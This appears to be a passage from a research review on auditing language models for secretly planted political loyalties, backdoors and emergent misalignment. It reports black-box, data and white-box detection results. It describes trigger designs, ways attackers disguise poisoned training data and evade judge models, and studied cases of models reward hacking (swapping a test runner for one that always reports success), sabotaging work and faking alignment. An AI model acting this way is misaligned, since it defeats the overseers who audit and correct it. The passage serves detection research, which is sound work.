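The 17 percent figure is the share of replies, five out of 30, in which the 7-billion-parameter model revealed its loyalty under direct questioning. An auditor who asked all 30 questions would have received five revealing answers but would have struggled to recognize them, because models often invent hidden loyalties when a question suggests one. Lamerton and Roger could compare each answer with the loyalty they had planted, which a real auditor can't do.

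### Why Petri couldn't tell the models apart

An automated auditor can create the condition by playing an extreme user. Lamerton and Roger ran Petri 20 times on each model at each level, with instructions that gave Petri the knowledge for that level, and did the same with the original Qwen models. Petri's judges scored every conversation on four measures, including how concerning it was and whether the model facilitated terrorism. The researchers also read the transcripts.

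The audits at the first three levels found no conversation in which the loyalty activated. This is unsurprising even at level three, where Petri was told to play an extremist but not which politician to support. If it had picked at random from 100 plausible politicians each time, 20 audits would have had only an 18 percent chance of including the right one.

The scores did not help either, since up to level four they were about the same for trained and untrained models. This is because they measure how harmful a conversation is, not whom it benefits, and a persistent user can get harmful answers out of the original Qwen models too. In an earlier, smaller set of audits, Lamerton and Roger found that the loyal models often looked more benign than the originals, probably because their training included so many refusals. An auditor who compared the two might have concluded that fine-tuning had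 made the model safer.

At level five, Petri played frustrated supporters of the correct politician who wanted to take extreme action. The loyalty now appeared in 8 of 20 conversations with the smallest model, 10 with the middle one and 8 with the largest. But the untrained version of the smallest model gave loyal-looking replies in 14 of 20. The planted behavior is helping users with something they ask for, which weak models often do anyway. In one conversation, the untrained model advised against violence, then suggested harmful actions after the user complained that its ideas were too slow and too weak. Because the user in these tests always supports the politician, any such lapse looks like loyalty.

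Changing the politician can separate the two explanations. When Lamerton and Roger repeated the level-five audit of the middle model with four other politicians, the one the model was loyal to stood out on three of Petri's four measures. With the static methods, the detection rate was 18 percent for that politician and 4 to 8 percent for the others. At level four, Petri's measures showed no meaningful difference. The comparison can confirm a suspicion, but the auditor must already know nearly the whole answer.

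Some of the audits failed because the model never acted on its loyalty during them. Even when Petri was given full information, the two larger models acted on the loyalty less often than in the researchers' own tests. The gap was much wider for three further models, for which Lamerton and Roger diluted the loyalty examples with ordinary chats to between 3 and 12.5 percent of the training data. These models acted on the loyalty in 55.5 to 64.5 percent of the researchers' test conversations. In Petri's level-five audits, two of them never did, and the third did in three of 20 audits.

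Lamerton and Roger think the models learned an especially narrow behavior and that an attacker with better data could make it more reliable. A more reliable loyalty would be more useful to the attacker, but an auditor who tries the right situation would also catch it more easily.

### The cost of a systematic search

An auditor who knows neither the politician nor the condition could test every combination and compare the activation rates. With 100 candidate principals, 100 conditions and 20 Petri audits for each pair, that takes

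100 × 100 × 20 = 200,000 audits.

The total falls to 50,000 with the 25 high-priority principals in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, and rises to four million with that essay's upper figure of 2,000 principals. Lamerton and Roger call such a search computationally prohibitive, which may be too strong. If an audit cost one dollar, a large developer could easily afford $200,000 to audit an important model, although most outside auditors couldn't.

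The results might also be easier to interpret than the size of the search suggests, because the other principals serve as controls. Suppose a model gives loyal-looking replies in 10 percent of audits whoever the principal is, and the right pair produces them in eight of 20 audits, as it did with the largest model. About four of the 9,999 wrong pairs would then reach at least eight by chance, and the auditor could test those again. With a model as compliant as the smallest Qwen, the right pair wouldn't stand out.

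The list of conditions is a bigger problem than the number of audits. A condition, like a trigger, can be almost anything, so the 100 on the list may not include the one under which the model acts on its loyalty.

Prompts that nearly match the trigger might help an auditor narrow the search if the model reacts to them. The model trained without refusals encouraged extreme acts against the politician in 39 percent of the conversations that invited them, and acts in favor of other politicians in 19 percent. It reacted most often to the politicians who most resembled the one it was loyal to, so an auditor could have followed these hints from one politician to the next. Including refusals in the other models' training removed nearly all of these hints, so precise targeting makes a loyalty harder to find as well as less likely to activate by mistake.

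### The backdoor without an audit

Lamerton and Roger trained their fixed-output backdoor to check whether the loyalty needed so many examples because of the training method. They used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen as the base model, with the same LoRA setup. The trigger was the sentence "I'm getting fed up with this sunset", and the payload was a declaration of love for the same politician. The backdoor began to work abruptly after 640 to 832 examples and worked every time by 896. The loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 examples to reach 70 percent. Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap to the complexity of the behavior.

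The study compares how hard the loyalty and the backdoor are to learn. It reports no audit of the backdoored model, so it doesn't show that the loyalty is harder to detect.

The comparison is rough even as a comparison of learning. The paper gives the backdoor's success rate throughout training but the loyalty's only at the end, so the loyalty's rate might have been close to 70 percent much earlier. Many of the loyalty's training examples taught the model when not to act on it. The loyalty's tests were also harder, because they used conversations written by a model that hadn't written any of the training data, whereas the backdoor's trigger sentence never changed.

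If the backdoor had been audited, a single prompt would probably have exposed it at level three, where the auditor knows the trigger. At the first two levels, the auditor probably wouldn't have guessed the trigger sentence, but the backdoor sometimes fired without it. After about 1,000 examples, it fired on 21 percent of inputs without the trigger, so 13 prompts would have given an auditor a 95 percent chance of seeing it. After 16,000 examples, the rate had fallen to 1 percent. If that rate also applies to ordinary questions, the 150 static prompts at a single level would still have had a 78 percent chance of eliciting a declaration of love for a politician at least once.

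Based on these figures, the backdoor would probably have been easier to find than the loyalty. But at the first two levels, this would have been because incomplete training caused misfires, without which the auditors would have found nothing in either model.

### Looking at the training data

Lamerton and Roger had much more success with the training data. They drew 100 conversations from each of the three diluted datasets and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each one was. The instructions did not mention politicians or loyalties.

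| Share of loyalty examples in the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, loyalty examples |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The monitor did not need any of the knowledge that the other auditors lacked. Lamerton and Roger point out that a reviewer reading one of the flagged examples would see a model giving operational guidance for political violence, which has no innocent reason to be in training data.

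Monitoring would be harder if loyalty examples were rarer. Across the three samples, Haiku gave the top rating to about 40 percent of the loyalty examples and 2 percent of the ordinary chats. If those rates hold, a dataset of a million conversations with 1,000 loyalty examples would produce about 400 correct flags and more than 20,000 false ones. A reviewer would have to read roughly 50 flagged conversations to find each real example, which would be tedious but possible.

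The larger limitation is that the planted examples were blatant. Training data for a model that softens news stories about a politician would contain nothing as alarming, so a monitor that rates each conversation separately might give every one a 1. The monitor might also have failed to flag the fixed-output backdoor, since an assistant that says it loves a politician is odd but hardly dangerous.

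Attackers can also disguise the data. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the method Draganov and colleagues used to make models favor the United Kingdom worked even against a judge model that had been told exactly how the attack operated and what to look for, and even after another model paraphrased every example. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that an attacker could split the poisoned data between pretraining and later training, so that neither part looks suspicious.

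### White-box tests so far

Lamerton and Roger conclude that auditors will probably need to supplement black-box audits with both data monitoring and white-box methods. They left the white-box tests to others, and progress has been slow. MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, which describes a research stream in a training program for AI safety researchers, still lists white-box audits of secretly loyal models as future work.

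The most relevant attempt is *LoyalLens*, a July 2026 hackathon project in which the developer 2vane trained pairs of small models on data that differed only in about 120 tokens of the answers. One model in each pair favored a fictional principal and the other was neutral. A linear probe separated the two models' activations perfectly (AUROC 1.00), even on prompts that didn't mention the principal.

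2vane contrasts this with the zero detection rate in the black-box audits, but the two tasks are very different. The probe relied on a twin of the suspect model that differed only in the loyalty, which an auditor could make only by knowing which answers the attacker had changed. The direction found for one principal also didn't work for another. *LoyalLens* separately tests whether a model favors its principal more when the principal has more at stake. The loyal models generally favored the principal, but the principal's interests didn't seem to guide their choices. This suggests the training planted a fixed preference rather than an aim.

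Participants could also audit *sl-organism-a-7b*, which Lamerton supplied without any description of its loyalty, making it suitable for a blind test. In *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*, one participant reports that the model answered direct questions only with denials. When the same business scenario named two different companies, the model seemed to favor one of them. The participant didn't compare these answers with the original Qwen model's or check them against the true loyalty, so we can't tell whether they had detected the loyalty.

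### How much a definite target helps

Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues argue in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for ICML 2026, that the auditor's best starting point may be the principal, the party the model is secretly loyal to. They say a secret loyalty gives defenders "a distinct but tractable defensive foothold" because it serves a specific party.

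The audits provide some support for this. The static methods made their first detections when they were given the politician's identity, but did no better when they were given the condition. Even with the right politician, at least 94 percent of replies revealed nothing.

A newer method could make it much cheaper to go through a list of candidate principals. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, gave a model a hidden instruction that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should behave helpfully because it had no opportunity. Amram collected its answers to everyday dilemmas, such as what to do with too much change from a cashier, and removed any that looked suspicious. A base model, which has had only pretraining, then scored each answer x to a question q under two descriptions of the assistant, A and B:

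Λ(x) = log P(x | A, q) − log P(x | B, q).

A positive score means the answer is more likely to come from the assistant in description A. One answer is weak evidence, so Amram added up the scores for 30 answers. The total distinguished the secretly harmful model from one without the instruction with an AUROC of 0.94. GPT-4.1 did no better than chance (0.48) at choosing between the two candidate instructions based on the same answers. When Amram compared six possible instructions at once, the base model picked the right one 56 percent of the time, against 17 percent for guessing.

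An auditor could score the same 30 answers against 100 possible principals without holding any new conversations. But Amram's hidden intention was part of the prompt for every answer, and the method hasn't been tried on a loyalty learned in training. A loyalty that stays dormant until an extremist turns up may not affect advice about a cashier's mistake. The descriptions also have to be specific. A description that mentioned only a "hidden intention" flagged a model instructed to love owls as readily as it flagged the harmful one.

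The position paper contrasts secret loyalties with unintended misalignment, which has no beneficiary to look for. Having a beneficiary doesn't necessarily make secret loyalties easier to find than fixed-output backdoors, which can also have a definite target. For example, the backdoor that Lamerton and Roger didn't audit has only one output, which includes the same politician's name.

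## Detection of broad misalignment that grows from narrow training

The models loyal to a politician performed one type of act, and only under a rare condition. In emergent misalignment, which is nearly the opposite, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behavior then behaves badly in many ways on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident, reported it in 2025 and published a version in *Nature* in January 2026.

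### Eight open questions

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on about 6,000 Python coding tasks, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The researchers adapted the examples from the sleeper agents' insecure-code task but used no trigger. The fine-tuned models then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts.

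The main test was eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would ask for if it had one wish. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, reports that GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers was 20 percent. At that rate, an auditor needs only 14 answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

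One control group learned to answer the same coding requests with secure code. The other learned the same flawed answers, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither group gave misaligned answers to the eight questions. Betley and colleagues suggested that writing flawed code on request doesn't imply malice, whereas secretly adding flaws to someone's program does.

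So the behavior was easy to find despite being highly varied, because it was often active and a judge could recognize it from a single instance. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, asked a GPT-4o model trained on bad car-maintenance advice for quick ways to get money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Variety makes an audit harder when each act looks ordinary, but these acts are conspicuous on their own.

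The effect is less common than early results suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open-source models, and it was more severe in larger models. Stopping training early usually prevented it, with little loss of performance on the task the model was learning.

### A compact change behind varied behavior

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce broad misalignment. According to Wang and colleagues, a rank-one adapter on a single weight matrix was enough, which suggests that varied behavior does not require a broad internal change. A singular value analysis would show the whole change in one term. Turner and colleagues also reported 14-billion-parameter models that gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time and remained coherent 99 percent of the time.

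This shows that a compact change can be enough. But the researchers fixed the rank in advance, so we can't infer from this that ordinary fine-tuning would produce one.

Soligo and colleagues found a similar simplicity in the activations in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Much as Anthropic had built its defection probes, they took the difference v between a misaligned model's average activations for misaligned and aligned answers. They then removed that direction from the activations of other models:

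h′ = h − (h · v̂) v̂,

where v̂ is v scaled to length one. As Syed (2026) recounts in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, a direction from one fine-tuned model suppressed misaligned behavior in others that had the same base but different training configurations. The directions from different training sets were also alike. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was mostly above 0.8. This is the shared internal state that would let one probe detect many behaviors.

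Wang and colleagues at OpenAI investigated what the state represents. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations, ranked the features by how much fine-tuning had increased their activation, and steered the model with the top 1,000. Of the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly, the strongest responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. The change in this feature alone also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

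Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues think the model learns such characters from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens a character who would give it, along with that character's other habits. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature made aligned models misaligned up to 62 percent of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

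There is also some evidence that models misaligned by different narrow datasets rely on some of the same attention heads. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads in each by how far the head moved the original model's activations toward the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If each top five were drawn at random, the chance of all three sharing even one head would be about one in a thousand. When the researchers replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the original model, misaligned answers fell from 50.7 to 12.5 percent in the financial model, from 41.7 to 11.1 percent in the sports model and from 38.9 to 22.9 percent in the medical model. The test used only nine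 prompts, but replacing randomly chosen heads in the same layers had a much smaller effect.

These results are the strongest evidence against the claim that varied behavior must leave a diffuse trace. An auditor might have found the toxic persona feature without knowing about the misalignment. When Wang and colleagues ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, that feature and three related to sarcasm were still in the top 100, a list short enough for a person to read.

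Wang and colleagues nevertheless call this a relatively straightforward audit. They already knew what the bad behavior was and had prompts that reliably produced it. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so misalignment was likely to be among the largest changes in the model.

### How far one direction carries

The shared direction depended on the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a wider range of training sets, including one in which the model expresses unpopular aesthetic preferences. They also rewrote some conversations as code with the same content. The table gives average similarities across layers.

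| Base model | Training sets compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

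Removing the wrong direction can increase misalignment. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.30 percent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28 percent.

The medical model's own direction still controlled most of its misalignment, so this doesn't mean the trace is diffuse. But an auditor needs examples of a model's misbehavior to calculate that model's direction, and a direction borrowed from a known case may not fit. Wang and colleagues also found that the insecure-code model had the most unusual pattern of persona features, although the toxic persona feature was active in it too. Monitoring several features may therefore work better than using one average direction.

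In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data, including insecure code. Their preliminary analysis is more encouraging for detection, because linear classifiers trained to detect harmfulness from one model's activations also worked well on the others. A trained classifier may ignore differences in format that a simple difference of averages includes, which could explain the disagreement with Li and colleagues.

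Directions have not transferred reliably between model families. Syed fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code and mapped each model's direction into the other models' activation spaces. Syed measured how often code appeared in answers to non-coding questions, which is a poor proxy for malice. Six of the 12 mapped directions substantially reduced this behavior, but random directions of the same size often worked about as well. Within each family, a direction separated the fine-tuned model's activations from the original's with 99.6 percent accuracy. This tests whether the model has changed, and an auditor would need the original model to run it.

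### Misalignment that needs a cue

The eight questions revealed misalignment because the models misbehaved without any special prompt. Betley and colleagues' original paper also included a backdoored model, which learned to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. Its broad misalignment also appeared only with the trigger. Without it, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the same questions.

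Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment can come to depend on a cue even when nobody plans it. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o models on a mix of fish recipes containing a poisonous ingredient and a larger number of safe recipes for other dishes. The models gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Changing "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip" in one question raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to 8.7 percent. The cue was a whole subject area, and the misaligned answers went well beyond recipes.

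Diluting insecure code with ordinary chats had a similar effect. At every mixture up to 90 percent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time on the standard test. When told in the system prompt to answer as a Python string, models whose data was only one-fifth insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer, an auditor would need at least 750 answers to the standard questions, but only about a dozen in the Python-string format.

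Further training on harmless chats had a larger effect, removing most of the misalignment and making the rest much harder to find. After 10,000 chats, the rate of misaligned answers was near zero on the standard test and 0.41 percent with the coding prompt, ten times the rate without it. Even an auditor who knew to use the coding prompt would need about 730 answers to detect the misalignment.

One of the original controls, models trained to write insecure code for educational purposes, also showed some misalignment. These models passed the standard test, but when Dubiński and colleagues presented the questions as material for a class, the GPT-4.1 version gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time. The GPT-4o version rarely did.

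Internal evidence might reveal conditional misalignment before anyone guesses the cue that triggers it. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples and found that the toxic persona feature rose when only 5 percent of the examples were bad, while their behavioral test still showed 0 percent misalignment. They didn't try prompts that resembled the training data. When Dubiński and colleagues used such prompts, they found misalignment in models trained on 5 percent insecure code. The feature may therefore have been detecting misalignment that the behavioral test missed, although the two groups used different mixtures and nobody has tested both methods on the same models.

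### Triggers and behavior that the data never shows

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, December 2025) describes how GPT-4.1 learned, from only 90 examples, to adopt a Hitler persona when special formatting tags were present. The model called itself ChatGPT and behaved normally without the tags, but with them it identified itself as Hitler 31 percent of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11 percent of the standard questions.

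In that case, the training data contained the trigger but not the misaligned behavior. In an inductive backdoor, the model infers both the trigger and the behavior. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the setting of the first film, the model instead adopted the original Terminator's murderous goals.

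The model would appear well-meaning in ordinary tests unless a prompt happened to include that year. Microsoft's scanner would also have trouble, because it looks for triggers that leak from memorized training data, and this data contains no trigger. A monitor that looks for alarming training examples, like the one that caught the politician's loyalists, would find only examples of good intentions. A person who recognized the films might guess the year, but only by noticing what the examples had in common.

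Attempts to suppress a persona can create new triggers. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that makes bad behavior seem requested or expected, so that the model generalizes less from it. Dubiński and colleagues trained the Hitler models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs, the persona almost disappeared without a system prompt, even when the question used the special format. Adding the training instruction brought it back in nearly every answer. In some models, so did "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which an auditor would have little reason to suspect because it forbids the behavior.

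### Safety training after reward hacking

In these experiments, researchers chose the bad examples. Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, began with reward hacking, which models learn by themselves. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, for example by making a program exit before its tests can fail. The researchers gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic had used for real models. The model learned to cheat, and it also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to accept its training while trying to preserve its own aims.

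Anthropic then applied ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. Misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some agentic tests, in which the model carries out tasks with tools. A company that tested the model on realistic agentic work would have caught the misalignment that conversation tests alone missed, because agentic work is a far broader cue than a password.

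The result has been hard to reproduce elsewhere. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, describes an attempt by the UK's AI Security Institute in which open models cheated consistently but became misaligned only in some runs. Yudelson and Ivanov trained one of those models, GPT-OSS 120b, and another open model, Kimi K2.5, without any documents about cheating. One learned to replace the program that ran its tests with a dummy that always reported success. Yet neither model showed misalignment beyond reward hacking on the standard questions, and Anthropic's own tests found no increase in misalignment in either. The researchers also ran Petri on one of the models and found no difference from the untrained version.

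Both of these models had become misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them directly on bad examples, so they weren't immune. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that Anthropic's documents led the model to group many different tricks into one trait, which it then associated with a malicious character. The documents that named the aim of pleasing reward models may have had a similar unifying effect.

A model can pass the standard misalignment test and still have changed in subtler ways. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, and it showed 0 percent misalignment on their main test. But it had become more deceptive in other tests, and its toxic persona feature was more active.

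### A goal or a character

Probably none of the models trained on bad code or advice pursues a goal. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models trained on wrong trivia answers, when asked what they would do with complete freedom, mentioned world domination, anarchy, personal gain, collecting all data and replacing human jobs. These are stock ambitions of fictional villains, and they don't form a single plan.

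A change in the character the model plays better explains why narrow training causes broad misalignment. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. A person who secretly puts flaws in a customer's code is more likely to be malicious in other ways, so training on such code makes the assistant more like that person. This also explains why the outcome changes when the training prompts ask for insecure code.

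But the character isn't consistent. Weckauff and colleagues asked their six models whether a description of an aligned AI or one of a misaligned AI fitted them better. The models trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96 percent of the time. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always chose the aligned one, although they gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries to between 65 and 97 percent of the test questions. Asking the models would therefore have missed the misalignment in half of them, even though none had been trained to conceal anything. In every model, the directions for harmful behavior and for self-description were nearly at right angles, so a probe for one could miss the other.

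Li and colleagues reject the idea of a general evil persona. They found that a fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful when the question was closer to the training examples, as measured in the original model's activations. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with only −0.08 across four original models told to act evil. But those four models varied widely, and the Olmo model told to be evil showed the same pattern as its fine-tuned version, so the comparison doesn't rule out a persona that is stronger in familiar settings.

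Either account is fairly good news for auditors. If misalignment is strongest near the training data, anyone who knows roughly what that data looked like can choose questions close to it. If it comes from a stock character, the model already has a representation of that character from pretraining, and researchers can study that representation in ordinary text. Marks and colleagues therefore expect internal audits to remain workable, since the causes of dangerous behavior would be familiar traits such as ambition or resentment.

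A hidden objective might offer neither advantage. A model that secretly favored one supplier would act on that preference where the supplier stood to gain, whether or not the situation resembled its training. It could also do so while remaining a polite and competent assistant, without activating a toxic persona feature. Pretraining text includes spies, lobbyists and paid reviewers, so models may have features for characters with concealed loyalties. But no one has shown that these features can distinguish a secretly loyal model from an honest one that has learned about such characters.

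The persona account could also be incomplete. Marks and colleagues leave open whether a model could acquire aims that belong to no character it simulates, and they think this could become more likely as companies do much more reinforcement learning after pretraining. Game-playing networks trained from random weights already learn to pursue goals without human characters to imitate. An aim learned this way might not reuse the representations that made emergent misalignment easy to find.
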